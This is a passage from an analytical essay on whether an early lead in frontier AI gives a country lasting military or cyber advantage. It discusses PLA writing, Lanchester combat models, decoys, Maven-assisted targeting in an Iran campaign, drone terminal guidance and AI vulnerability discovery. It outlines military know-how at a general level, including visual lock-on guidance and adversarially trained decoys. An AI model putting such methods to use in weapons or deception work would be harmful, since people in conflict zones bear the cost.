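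Russia was poorer than Britain in most respects, so its failure might have had little to do with electricity. To check this, Ding and Dafoe looked at submarines, a narrower technology from the same period, and found that Russia kept up with Britain much better. This supports their explanation, but the comparison covers only two countries, and Russian submarines relied on imported German engines. Poor generalship and supply also contributed to the defeat at Tannenberg.

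On this account, the best predictor of military strength in AI is a large supply of competent engineers who can adapt models to particular jobs, while star researchers and the very best models matter less. The United States and China both have plenty of engineers, so the theory distinguishes them from weaker countries more clearly than from each other. It also suggests that a lead in frontier models is the wrong thing to measure. The Cipher Brief quotes figures from Stanford's AI Index that rank the United States 24th in the world in AI adoption, at 28%, against 61% in Singapore. Those figures cover civilian use and are weak evidence about the supply of engineers, but they show that a country that leads in building models can still lag in using them.

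If AI followed the same timetable as electricity, starting from the deep-learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s, its largest military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. The United States used language models against Iran in 2026, but this is consistent with that timetable, because navies also used radio in war about a decade before they had it working throughout their fleets.

### Why AI might spread faster

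There are good reasons to doubt that AI will take so long. Electrification required generators, wiring and new machines, whereas armed forces already own computers and networks. They can often replace an old model with a new one on the same equipment. Running a frontier model takes far less computing power than training it. People can also give today's models instructions in ordinary language, so users need less training. Ding and Dafoe, writing before such models were in wide use, acknowledge evidence that newer general-purpose technologies have taken less time to raise productivity.

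AI can also help with its own adoption. A model that writes software can help connect itself to an old supply database, whereas an electric motor could not redesign the factory around it. Much of the work also needs doing only once, so a military that spent 18 months on data, security approval and connections for its first model might install the next in weeks.

A lead in models would matter more if both sides adopted them faster. If fielding a model took three years, a rival that did it slightly faster could erase a six-month lead. The same percentage difference in speed would save the rival only a few days if fielding took one month.

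But much of the delay with radio came from a dispute over authority, which better software would not have settled. Armed forces still have to decide who may act on a model's advice and who answers for the result. Front-line units also face enemies who will try to cut their links to distant data centres. In March 2026 the US Army announced Project ARIA, which is meant to produce AI that works without reliable communications, but the project is still at an early stage. Anthropic's claim that governments can field new capabilities in weeks is therefore more plausible for a headquarters office than for a drone unit under electronic attack.

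### What Chinese military writers say

How quickly China can field AI matters as much as how quickly America can. The Cipher Brief suggests that China can do it quickly, since it can put its technology companies to work for its military "tomorrow" while the United States has to pass a bill first. Chinese military writers are less confident that China can move that fast.

*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, reviewed more than 100 articles from January 2024 to July 2025. Most came from 16 research journals where people connected with the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, often publish. Xi Jinping, China's leader, has described the PLA's modernisation as three steps: acquiring modern weapons, connecting them through information technology, and then using AI to manage the information and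 automate the weapons. The PLA calls the last step *intelligentization*. It hopes to match or surpass the American military by the middle of the century, and it sees AI as a rare chance to leap ahead.

Most of this writing is about integration, mainly in the *kill chain*, the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. Two writers from an air defence brigade, for example, proposed that commanders stop assigning weapons to targets in advance. Software would publish a live list of targets, compare the available weapons and assign each target to the most suitable one. This works only if sensors and launchers across the armed forces share data quickly and securely, and a better model cannot make up for a missing connection. Other articles address problems with these connections, such as bandwidth, delays and jamming.

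Chinese writers also worry about data. The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, and its researchers report shortages of realistic data for air combat and underwater operations. They propose collecting more, standardising measurements, adding simulated data and designing algorithms that can learn from less data.

Officers are another concern. The PLA has long complained of "five incapables", a list of things its officers struggle to do, including judging a situation and making decisions independently. An article in the PLA's newspaper compared new equipment to a violin, whose sound depends on the player. Writers suggest standard courses in AI, and one group proposes temporarily sending military personnel to large civilian construction projects that use AI. Some also warn that an enemy could feed false signals to Chinese systems, and that commanders might stop looking beyond the options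 a model offers them.

Defence experts had made these complaints before. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the obstacles they saw, based on 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022.

The PLA has made some progress. Army, navy and air force units report using AI to manage warehouses, and in 2024 China created an Information Support Force to run the military's networks. In January 2026 state television reported that researchers at a military university had tested a system that could let one person control more than 200 drones. But Wang and colleagues found that the PLA publications discussed faster battlefield decisions and cooperation between machines only as concepts, with no evidence of concrete applications.

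Several of these obstacles resemble the ones Estes describes in the United States. China's government can give its military a commercial model quickly, but it cannot get combat data or experienced users just by ordering them. The review is better evidence of what the PLA finds difficult than of how long it will take to overcome those difficulties. Journal articles may not match what units do, some of the journals offered only abstracts online, and the most sensitive work is probably secret. The review does not show whether the PLA fields AI faster or slower than the American military. China's large drone industry could still help the PLA field AI in large numbers once the software works.

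### What a first mover could gain

If the leader does field a much better model first, its advantages would be real but "easy to overstate", Weisiger (2025) argues in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. He asks what a military would gain from the better decisions and the faster ones that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might allow. AGI is usually understood as AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities.

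Better decisions can only help so much in war because opponents try to be unpredictable. Suppose an attacker can go north or south and a defender can guard only one route. If the defender chooses by tossing a coin, the attacker will find the route open half the time, however clever the attacker is. In 1940 Germany defeated France by advancing through the Ardennes while the Allies expected the main attack farther north. If the Allies had reacted sooner, they might have cut off and surrounded the German army. Weisiger argues that an AGI could have identified the best option, but that option would still have been a gamble.

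This holds only while the attacker cannot see which route the defender has chosen. An attacker whose AI system could work it out from satellite images and radio traffic would win far more than half the time, and one whose system found a third route would have an option that the game leaves out. Weisiger's argument is therefore stronger for AI used in planning than for AI used in intelligence gathering or invention. He does allow for surveillance that leaves nowhere on the battlefield to hide, and for drone swarms that overwhelm local defences.

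Better models do not by themselves make a stronger military, partly because opponents adapt. In Ukraine, both sides have responded to drones with jamming and simple netting. Such a response can end an advantage long before the rival has an equally good model. If a lead would otherwise be usable for nine months but the rival finds an adequate countermeasure in four, the leader has about four months of full advantage. Heavy fire also destroys equipment quickly, so a military with AGI could fight only as fast as its factories replaced its losses.

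The gains would be greatest against weak opponents. Weisiger expects AI to widen the existing gap between advanced and unprepared militaries, but expects an advanced military without AGI to be at less of a disadvantage, partly because simpler AI already provides much of the speed. Winning battles also does not guarantee the political result a government wants. The United States had ample military power in Afghanistan and Iraq but still could not impose the kind of government it preferred.

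All of this evidence comes from wars in which people invented both the weapons and the countermeasures. Aschenbrenner expects automated researchers to produce new weapons faster than any rival could respond. If that happened, Weisiger's examples from Ukraine would be a poor guide. But the leading country would still need time to build the weapons and train its forces to use them, and its rival could use that time to prepare.

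## What AI adds on the battlefield

How much a military gains from putting a better model into service before its rival depends on what decides the fighting. In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette and six RAND colleagues (2026) divide warfare into four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, central against local command, and cyberattack against cyberdefence. They advise the American military to look for uses of AI that "leverage mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience". Mass and deception go against long-standing American habits, because the United States has preferred a few excellent weapons to many adequate ones and has put much more effort into seeing its enemies than into misleading them.

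### Quantity against quality

An F-35 fighter costs about $80 million. The Pentagon buys such aircraft on the theory that better weapons make up for smaller numbers. Burdette and colleagues examine the theory with a model of combat that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester devised during the First World War. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, derives it as follows. R red units fight G green units. In each unit of time, every red unit destroys r green ones and every green unit destroys g red ones, so the numbers change at the rates

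dR/dt = −gG and dG/dt = −rR.

Dividing one equation by the other removes time, and integrating the result gives

rR² − gG² = constant.

If the constant is positive, green runs out of units first, and if it is negative, red does. A side's fighting strength is therefore its effectiveness times the square of its numbers, which is why the result is called *Lanchester's square law*. Numbers are squared because a force that is twice as large fires twice as many shots and also gives the enemy twice as many targets to get through.

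ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won*, a summary of the RAND report, gives the example of 300 aircraft fighting 950 cheap drones, with each aircraft nine times as effective as a drone. The aircraft have a strength of 9 × 300² = 810,000 and the drones have 950² = 902,500, so the drones win. The square root of the difference, 92,500, gives the number of surviving drones, about 304. The winning side therefore loses about 646 drones to destroy 300 aircraft, slightly more than two drones per aircraft. A ninefold advantage would mean nine drones lost for every aircraft only if the two sides had equal numbers.

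In general, a force can offset an opponent's advantage in effectiveness by multiplying its own numbers by the square root of that advantage. Burdette and colleagues estimate that Germany's Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, was about nine times as lethal as the American P-51D Mustang. Three times as many Mustangs as Me 262s would have offset this. They think nine to one is probably about the largest advantage anyone can get over a capable opponent. One pair of aircraft is weak evidence for such a limit, and anyone who expects AI to compress decades of weapons research into a few years, as Aschenbrenner does, would reject it. But even if one side had a hundredfold advantage, the other would need only ten times the numbers to offset it.

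AI matters here mainly because it makes large numbers of aircraft cheaper. An aircraft without a pilot needs no ejection seat or life support, and its owner can store it for years like a missile, testing it occasionally. RAND estimates that a crewed Chinese J-20 would cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the XQ-58 Valkyrie, an experimental American drone. If the 300 aircraft in the example cost as much as J-20s, the 950 drones would cost as much as 202 J-20s, so the winning side would have spent a third less than the losing side.

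The drones win only if they can all fight at once. MacKay points out that the equations assume an even mixing of forces, with every unit able to reach the enemy throughout the battle. The same forces get very different results if they meet in other ways:

| How they fight | Winner | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | Drones | About 304 drones |
| The drones arrive in two waves of 475 | Aircraft | About 200 aircraft |
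| One-on-one duels | Aircraft | About 194 aircraft |

The duels follow Lanchester's *linear law*, under which strength is effectiveness times numbers, here 2,700 against 950. *Modeling Competitive Dynamics with Heterogeneous Lanchester Equations* (2019) associates this law with "ancient conditions", and the square law with modern forces that can aim and concentrate their fire. The linear law also fits artillery that fires into an area rather than at particular targets. *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021) explains that under the linear law, a few extra soldiers can no longer make up for poor fighting ability. To win, the owner of the drones would need more than 2,700 of them, which would cost almost twice as much as the aircraft.

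The case for cheap drones depends on whether they can concentrate in one place, and a sensible opponent would try to stop them. Fast aircraft could attack one part of the swarm and leave before the rest arrived, or bomb the drones on the ground. American pilots often caught the Me 262 during takeoff or landing, when it could not use its speed.

Range can matter even more. *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026) simulated fights between two swarms and found that if the defenders' weapons fell short of a certain range, the attackers fought as though there were 10 to 100 times as many of them. The result applies only to that scenario, but it concerns range, which Lanchester's equations leave out. Aircraft with long-range missiles might destroy many drones before any drone could fire.

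The equations also leave out ammunition, reinforcements and luck. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) notes that simulations based on Lanchester's model have poorly matched the records of historical battles. The model is useful for showing how quality and numbers trade off under stated conditions, but it can't predict who would win an air war over Taiwan.

If the square law roughly holds, it disadvantages a country that leads in software but trails in manufacturing. Suppose better AI made each American drone 50% more effective than its Chinese equivalent. China could cancel the advantage with about 22% more drones, because the square root of 1.5 is about 1.22. That might not be difficult, given the size of its drone industry.

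The United States could build up its own numbers instead. CENTCOM, the American military command for the Middle East, says the country first used low-cost one-way attack drones in combat during the Iran campaign. In *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution*, Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) think that large numbers of cheap, expendable drones could help the United States deter or defeat an opponent with bigger forces. They say the Pentagon would have to change its doctrine, training, facilities and culture to make this work.

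### Hiding against finding

A large force is of little use against an enemy it can't find. Some people expect AI to make finding it easy. *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War* (Opinio Juris, 2026) quotes Christian Brose of the arms company Anduril, who predicted that hiding would become far more difficult "in a world that is becoming one giant sensor".

Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception*, argue that AI could help the side that is hiding at least as much as the side searching for it. American officers were already promising near-perfect knowledge of the battlefield in the 1990s, but they never achieved it. Geist and Blumenthal describe a "fog of war machine", software that plans deception automatically. Burdette and colleagues, who include Geist, develop the idea. The software might place decoys, generate fake radio traffic, and move troops while no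 satellite is overhead. Sometimes it would deliberately expose real units to add to the confusion.

One way to make convincing fakes is to train two AI systems against each other. The first imitates, say, the radar reflection of a missile launcher, and the second tries to tell the imitations from real recordings. Each learns from the other's results, so the fakes improve until the second system can no longer reject them reliably. The hider has an advantage because it owns the launchers and can record them from every angle, while the finder has fewer recordings, some of which may be fakes. The hider can also add false traces to its genuine signals so that real equipment looks like a decoy.

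Cheap decoys can defeat good sensors if there are enough of them. Suppose a defender hides 10 real launchers among 90 decoys, and the attacker's software recognises 90% of the launchers but also mistakes 10% of the decoys for launchers. It will pick out nine launchers and nine decoys, so an attacker who fires one missile at each will waste half the missiles. With 990 decoys, it will pick out nine launchers and 99 decoys, and the attacker will waste 92% of the missiles. To get back to wasting half, the attacker needs software that mistakes only about 1% of the decoys for launchers.

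Decoys are cheap only if they are simple. A wooden launcher may fool a camera but not a heat sensor or a radar, and a decoy that never moves will look suspicious after a few days. The more kinds of sensor the searching side combines, the more each decoy has to imitate and the more it costs. An attacker with plenty of cheap drones could also use them to inspect each object up close, or hit everything. Which side has the advantage therefore depends on the prices of decoys, sensors and weapons, and nobody has published figures good enough to settle the question in general.

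ScienceBlog reports a mathematical argument that favours the hider. Combining data from many sensors into one picture is *NP-hard*, which means that no known method can solve every case quickly as the problem grows. Delivery companies also face NP-hard problems when they plan routes, and approximate answers serve them well, but they don't have an opponent trying to confuse them. Geist and Blumenthal's stronger point is that approximate methods rest on assumptions, and an opponent who knows the assumptions can break them. A better model also can't recover information that the sensors never collected.

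Some evidence from real wars suggests that deception still works under heavy surveillance. In August 2024 Ukraine surprised Russia by invading its Kursk region, although both sides had drones over most of the front. The operation shows that an army can hide its intentions briefly, but it is little evidence of what automated deception would add. Geist and Blumenthal offer mostly older examples, such as how the British tried to convince Germany that the Allies would land at Calais instead of Normandy. They concede that commanders have often avoided deception because it takes resources away from fighting and does harm if the enemy sees through it.

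Better deception would make an AI lead harder to judge as well as harder to use. Geist and Blumenthal expect countries to become more nervous when they can't tell how strong their opponents are. Deception also doesn't protect a force from the missiles that hit it.

### Central against local command

Burdette and colleagues expect armed forces to keep *mission command*, in which senior commanders set the aims and local units decide how to achieve them. They do not expect faster analysis to lead to a single headquarters running the whole battle with one very capable AI system, or cheap autonomous weapons to lead to each unit or swarm deciding for itself.

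A platoon and its headquarters each have information that the other lacks. The platoon may know that a bridge has collapsed, while headquarters knows that reinforcements are an hour away. AI can help both reason, but headquarters can't use what the platoon knows until the report arrives, and the enemy will be jamming the radios.

*Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, an article in an Army War College publication, illustrates the division of work with a scene set in Ukraine. AI detects heat signatures and supply movements in a ravine and flags that the enemy may be preparing an artillery position there. A local soldier requests a strike through DELTA, Ukraine's battlefield information system, without waiting for a full report, while analysts at headquarters keep studying the wider battle. The scene doesn't test whether this arrangement works, but it explains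 why the soldier at the front doesn't need to see everything.

This argument is strongest when communications are poor. If a military can reliably keep its links open, headquarters can direct a great deal from a distance. The American campaign against Iran was closer to this situation. Local command also affects how much a lead in models helps, because a model small enough to run on a front-line unit's own equipment will usually be weaker than the best ones in a data centre.

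### Maven and Claude in the Iran campaign

The United States began its air and missile campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, on February 28, 2026. Its planners used the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir built and which grew out of Project Maven. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, explains how it works:

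1. Maven collects data from satellites, drones, radars, intercepted signals and documents. CENTCOM's version drew on 179 sources in 2024.
2. Image-recognition software finds possible targets and draws a yellow box around each one. People check the labels.
3. A user selects a target. Maven ranks the aircraft and weapons that could strike it, taking account of distance, fuel and time.
4. The user orders the strike and watches the result in the same program.

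Palantir added Anthropic's Claude after the two companies became partners in late 2024. Claude let people question the data in ordinary language, and a former Maven official said that language models could also look for patterns in thousands of detections over time. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that commanders could ask for a list of radar stations or missile batteries ranked by importance. After a strike, the system could read the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Hvylya's *1,000 Targets in 24 Hours*, citing the Washington Post, adds that the system suggested targets and supplied their coordinates.

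It is hard to say how much of this work Claude did. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes* reports that a Pentagon official also credited Grok, a model from Musk's company xAI. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, stresses that targeting consists of many separate tasks with different degrees of automation, including tracking objects, matching weapons to targets and estimating harm to civilians. How closely people supervised each task in Iran remains unclear.

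#### Speed

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The White House counted more than 13,000 after 38 days, including over 2,000 command posts and related sites, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets. RUSI's researchers think the United States had never carried out precision strikes at such a rate in its modern history.

The usual comparison is with the "shock and awe" bombing that opened the invasion of Iraq in 2003. According to the Nigerian magazine Tell, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, said the first 24 hours in Iran were nearly double that scale. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, put the tempo at more than double. CSIS gives a much larger increase, calling 1,000 targets a day "a tenfold increase over what was possible" before Maven.

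These claims don't fit together well. A tenfold increase would mean the old limit was about 100 targets a day. But on the first day of the main bombing in 2003, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff expected to hit "several hundred targets" in the coming hours, according to *Shock and Awe Begins* (2003), and the Navy launched 320 cruise missiles. A doubling in the number of strikes is more believable, though other causes may explain much of it. The United States had sent more than 200 fighter jets and two aircraft carriers to the region, and its planners had probably chosen many of the first day's targets in advance, as they had in 2003.

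The saving in labour is much larger. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the best targeting team of the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Drew Cukor, the first head of Project Maven, told an interviewer that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it.

Most or all of those exercises took place before Claude joined the system, so the best-documented gain came from image recognition and putting the data in one place. A rival could copy both without a frontier model. An anonymous official credited language models with a further fivefold increase in targeting speed, but no public test supports that number.

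Faster planning produces more strikes only while there are aircraft and weapons to carry them out. Kane and Chaudhry, citing a book on Project Maven, say the programme can now reach 5,000 targets in a day. Yet by the third week of the war, according to Al-Monitor's *Five things to know about Project Maven* (2026), the Americans were hitting between 300 and 500 a day. They may have slowed partly because they had already struck the obvious targets. But Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) reported that the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said the war had shown a need to plan operations against a 90-day picture of munitions stocks. Once software can find targets faster than factories can replace missiles, a better model adds little to the number of strikes, though it might still help planners choose which targets are worth a missile.

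Computing power is a second limit. At its peak, Maven processed about 20 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day. Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* reports that peak daily use rose more than fortyfold during the campaign. Stanley said his biggest fear was that the Pentagon might not be able to keep up with demand. The American advantage in chips helps only if enough of the chips are on networks cleared for secret data.

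#### Results

A count of targets measures what American forces did, not the effect on Iran. Destroying an air defence radar matters if it lets bombers through, and hitting an empty warehouse hardly matters, but each adds one to the count. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance, and the Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense specific examples of what the activity had produced.

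The evidence on Iran's ability to fight back is mixed. One person told the Washington Post that Maven and Claude had weakened Iran's ability to retaliate by turning weeks of planning into real-time operations. Cooper said American forces had sunk 17 Iranian naval vessels. But Tell's report of his remarks also says Iran had responded with more than 500 ballistic missiles and about 2,000 drones. The published record does not show whether Iran would have launched more if American forces had not used AI.

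A fair test would compare two similar campaigns, one with Maven and one without, but no such pair exists. The closest comparison is with earlier American air campaigns against weaker opponents. The United States also won quickly against Iraq in 1991 and 2003, which suggests caution about how much to credit to AI. The campaign is good evidence that a large military can use frontier models in a real war. But Iran had far less ability than China to jam links, attack data centres or hide behind large numbers of decoys, so the campaign is poor evidence of how the models would perform against a military that could interfere with them.

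Speed can also spread errors. On the first day an American missile hit a school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. Officials blamed outdated intelligence, and it is unclear whether AI played any part.

### Guided drones in Ukraine

Ukraine is a harder test in one respect, because both sides constantly jam each other's signals. A pilot usually steers a small attack drone by watching video from its camera. Near the target, hills or jammers often cut the link, and the drone misses.

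Software can take over from a drone's pilot for the last few hundred metres. The pilot chooses a target, such as a tank, and marks it on the screen. The software stores what the tank looks like and searches each new video frame for the closest match. It measures how far the match is from the centre of the picture and turns the drone to reduce the distance. It repeats this many times a second until the drone hits, without needing a radio link. Smoke, trees or a similar vehicle nearby can make the software lose the tank or follow the wrong object.

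Kateryna Bondar, who studies Ukraine's use of military AI at CSIS, estimated in 2025 that such guidance raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, 100 drones would score 75 hits instead of 15. Under the square law, making each drone five times as effective is worth as much as having 2.2 times as many. The estimate doesn't come from a controlled trial, and the results surely vary with the weather, the pilot and the amount of jamming. But it suggests a far bigger effect on hits than any that officials have documented for language models in Iran.

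The software that does this is small and cheap enough for a drone that will fly only once. It relies little on frontier models, and neither side could expect to be the only one with it for long. Both armies also get around jamming without AI by flying drones that unroll a thin optical cable behind them, which carries the video and the pilot's commands. Jammers can't disrupt the signal in the cable, but the cable limits the drone's range and can snag.

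In *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, Ruzic (2026) argues that shortages push America's adversaries towards design choices that make their weapons deadlier in practice than Western purchasing methods allow. He draws on data about strikes by the Lancet, a Russian drone that circles over an area before diving on its target. He thinks the United States has the technology it needs but its institutions hold it back. Strike data can show that the Lancet works, but it is harder to prove that scarcity helped. Countries at war also learn quickly because they use their weapons every day, and a rich country at war might learn just as fast.

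## Using early access to repair computer systems before rivals can attack them

A country with the best model for finding software flaws can repair its own systems before a rival has a model as good. Those repairs remain useful after the rival catches up, whereas an advantage in targeting shrinks. Repairs also threaten nobody, which makes them an almost pure form of deterrence by denial.

### From discovery to installation

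Attackers can use a software flaw against an organisation until it installs a repair, or *patch*, so finding the flaw is only the first step. Someone then has to check that the flaw is real and report it privately to the software's maintainers, who write, test and release the patch. Every organisation that runs the software has to install the patch, which can mean shutting down a hospital's records or a factory's controls for an hour.

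Suppose a rival gets an equally good model 180 days after the defender does. The defender takes 30 days to find a flaw and more time to check and report it, and the maintainers take 14 days to write the patch. As users install it, the number of unrepaired machines halves every 30 days if they are quick and every 90 days if they are slow. The table shows the share of machines still open to attack when the rival gets its model.

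| Time to check and report | Quick installation | Slow installation |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 9% | 44% |
| 90 days | 35% | 70% |

In the best case, the patch comes out on day 74 and has 106 days to spread before the head start ends. In the worst case it has 46 days, and 70% of machines are still vulnerable at the end. Adding two months to the lead would reduce that share to 44%. Getting users to install the patch quickly would reduce it to 35% without any change in the lead.

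Attackers may strike before the rival's model is ready. A patch gives anyone who studies it a clue to where the flaw was, so an unpatched machine can be in more danger after the patch is released than before.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave defenders a head start in April 2026, when it shared its Mythos Preview model with selected partners through *Project Glasswing* (2026). The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use. It said the model had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known for its security.

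Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing in June 2026 by adding about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power and water (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

Partners that controlled their own software made quick progress. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update (May 2026), they found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

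Open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain, was a harder case. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. The Decoder reproduced its results for May, and Anthropic (2026) has since published a count for November:

| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
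| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch rose from 6% to 12%, but the backlog tripled. Maintainers patched about 100 flaws a month between the two dates. At that rate they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even with no new reports. The real backlog is probably smaller, since some reports are mistaken and some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it.

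The top row counts every distinct crash or suspected flaw before anyone has checked it, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). Outside security firms confirmed 94% of the 6,376 they reviewed, but Anthropic gives priority to the findings that look most serious, so the share may be lower among the rest.

Anthropic says that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, the figure used in the example above. That average presumably covers only flaws that have been patched, so it makes maintainers look faster than they are. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were overloaded, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. Anthropic's business customers patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy. These customers were mostly repairing their own code, so they didn't have to wait for volunteers. For many organisations,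 people who can check and repair code are therefore scarcer than models that can find flaws in it.

Outsiders who checked Anthropic's claims found real software flaws but also exaggeration. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) reported that Claude had rated 91.5% of the flaws as serious, while the software's maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Garrity, who works for a company that sells data on software flaws, also found 202 repairs in Anthropic's detailed list, although Anthropic claimed 421 in its summary.

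Mythos reported five flaws in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, but only one was a security problem, according to curl's maintainer in Stenberg (2026), *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*. A community search afterwards led to patches for 18 more, all of low or medium severity, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*. People without exclusive access to the best model can evidently still find many flaws.

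The security expert Bruce Schneier goes further in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026). He denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws and objects that Anthropic asks people to trust it without releasing the details. Tests by the British government's AI Security Institute suggest that Mythos was a real advance when it appeared. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos was the first model to finish the simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version succeeded in six of ten a month later.

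But Anthropic did not have this advance to itself for long. The institute had estimated that models' cyber abilities were doubling every 4.7 months, and The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reported that both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had exceeded that trend. CAISI's July test with browser flaws suggests that the head start over Chinese companies was longer.

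### The NSA and the order of June 2

The US National Security Agency (NSA) protects military networks and breaks into foreign ones, and Mythos is useful for both jobs. *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026) reports that senior NSA officials argued it would be far harder to find and patch flaws in the Pentagon's systems without the model. Current and former officials said Mythos was also being tested to see whether it could get into highly protected foreign networks. The NSA kept using it despite the Pentagon's feud with Anthropic, and one former official said stopping would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament". These officials had an interest in keeping the model, so their remarks are better evidence that the NSA values Mythos than of how many flaws it has helped repair.

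The NSA's jobs of protecting American computers and spying on foreign ones conflict when it finds a flaw in software used around the world. If it reports the flaw, the patch protects American computers but also Chinese ones, and the NSA loses a way into foreign networks. If it keeps the flaw secret, American systems stay vulnerable, and the risk grows as rivals get AI models that could find the same flaw. The White House published rules for making such choices in 2017, but the public seldom learns how agencies apply them.

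The government also wants to see new models early. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May. The order gave agencies 30 to 60 days to begin strengthening the country's defences, with priority for national security and Department of War systems, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). It also provided for an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse and wider access to defensive AI tools for state and local authorities (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026).

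For new models, the order set up a voluntary procedure:

1. Within 60 days, the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, were to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. The developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, points out that this comes with conditions on confidentiality and intellectual property.
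3. The developer may work with the government to choose the trusted partners, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

The order forbids using this procedure to create mandatory licensing, as the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access to new models* reported. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) says early drafts called for a longer and stricter review.

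Thirty days is enough to learn what a model can do, warn the operators of important systems and start searching those systems for flaws, but rarely enough to finish the repairs. In the example above, even the quick defender had no patch until day 74. Most repairs would have to happen while the trusted partners had the model, or after its public release.

The procedure also can't give American defenders a head start on models from companies that don't take part. In August the administration told the leading American developers that it would review their new models, but the review exempts open models, including many Chinese ones. If a Chinese company released an open-weight model as good as Mythos, attackers and defenders would get it on the same day.

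Restrictions meant to keep a model from rivals can also block friendly defenders from using it. On June 12 the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic responded by switching both off worldwide until the government lifted the ban.

### The PHP emergency

The Next Web reported that security researchers had found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites, after audits with OpenAI and Google models. The flaws could let an attacker take over a website's server without logging in. PHP's developers kept the details secret while they prepared patches, which they released on October 21, 2026.

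The flaws did not stay secret until the patches were released. Amazon's security team, quoted in *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026), recorded an attempted attack on one of its decoy servers on October 17, four days before the release. The team could not tell how the attacker had learned of the flaws. More attempts followed in the hours before the release, and *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reported that mass activity began shortly after it.

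Some defenders acted very quickly. The company behind WordPress.com worked with PHP's security team and had protected all the sites it hosts by the evening of October 21, according to Stewart (2026), in *Your WordPress.com Site Is Protected Against PHP2Shell Vulnerabilities*. Its engineers could protect every customer at once. Other organisations took their websites offline until they could install the patches.

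Many websites had no such help. In an earlier sample of WordPress sites, Censys' *Why Are WordPress Sites Still Running EOL PHP?* found that only about 30% had an up-to-date version of PHP. More than 20% used a version that PHP's developers had stopped supporting in November 2022. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* notes that version 8.1 and all older versions received no official patch in October. The numerical example is too optimistic here because it assumes that everyone eventually installs the patch. If a fifth of machines never get one, a longer lead won't protect them.

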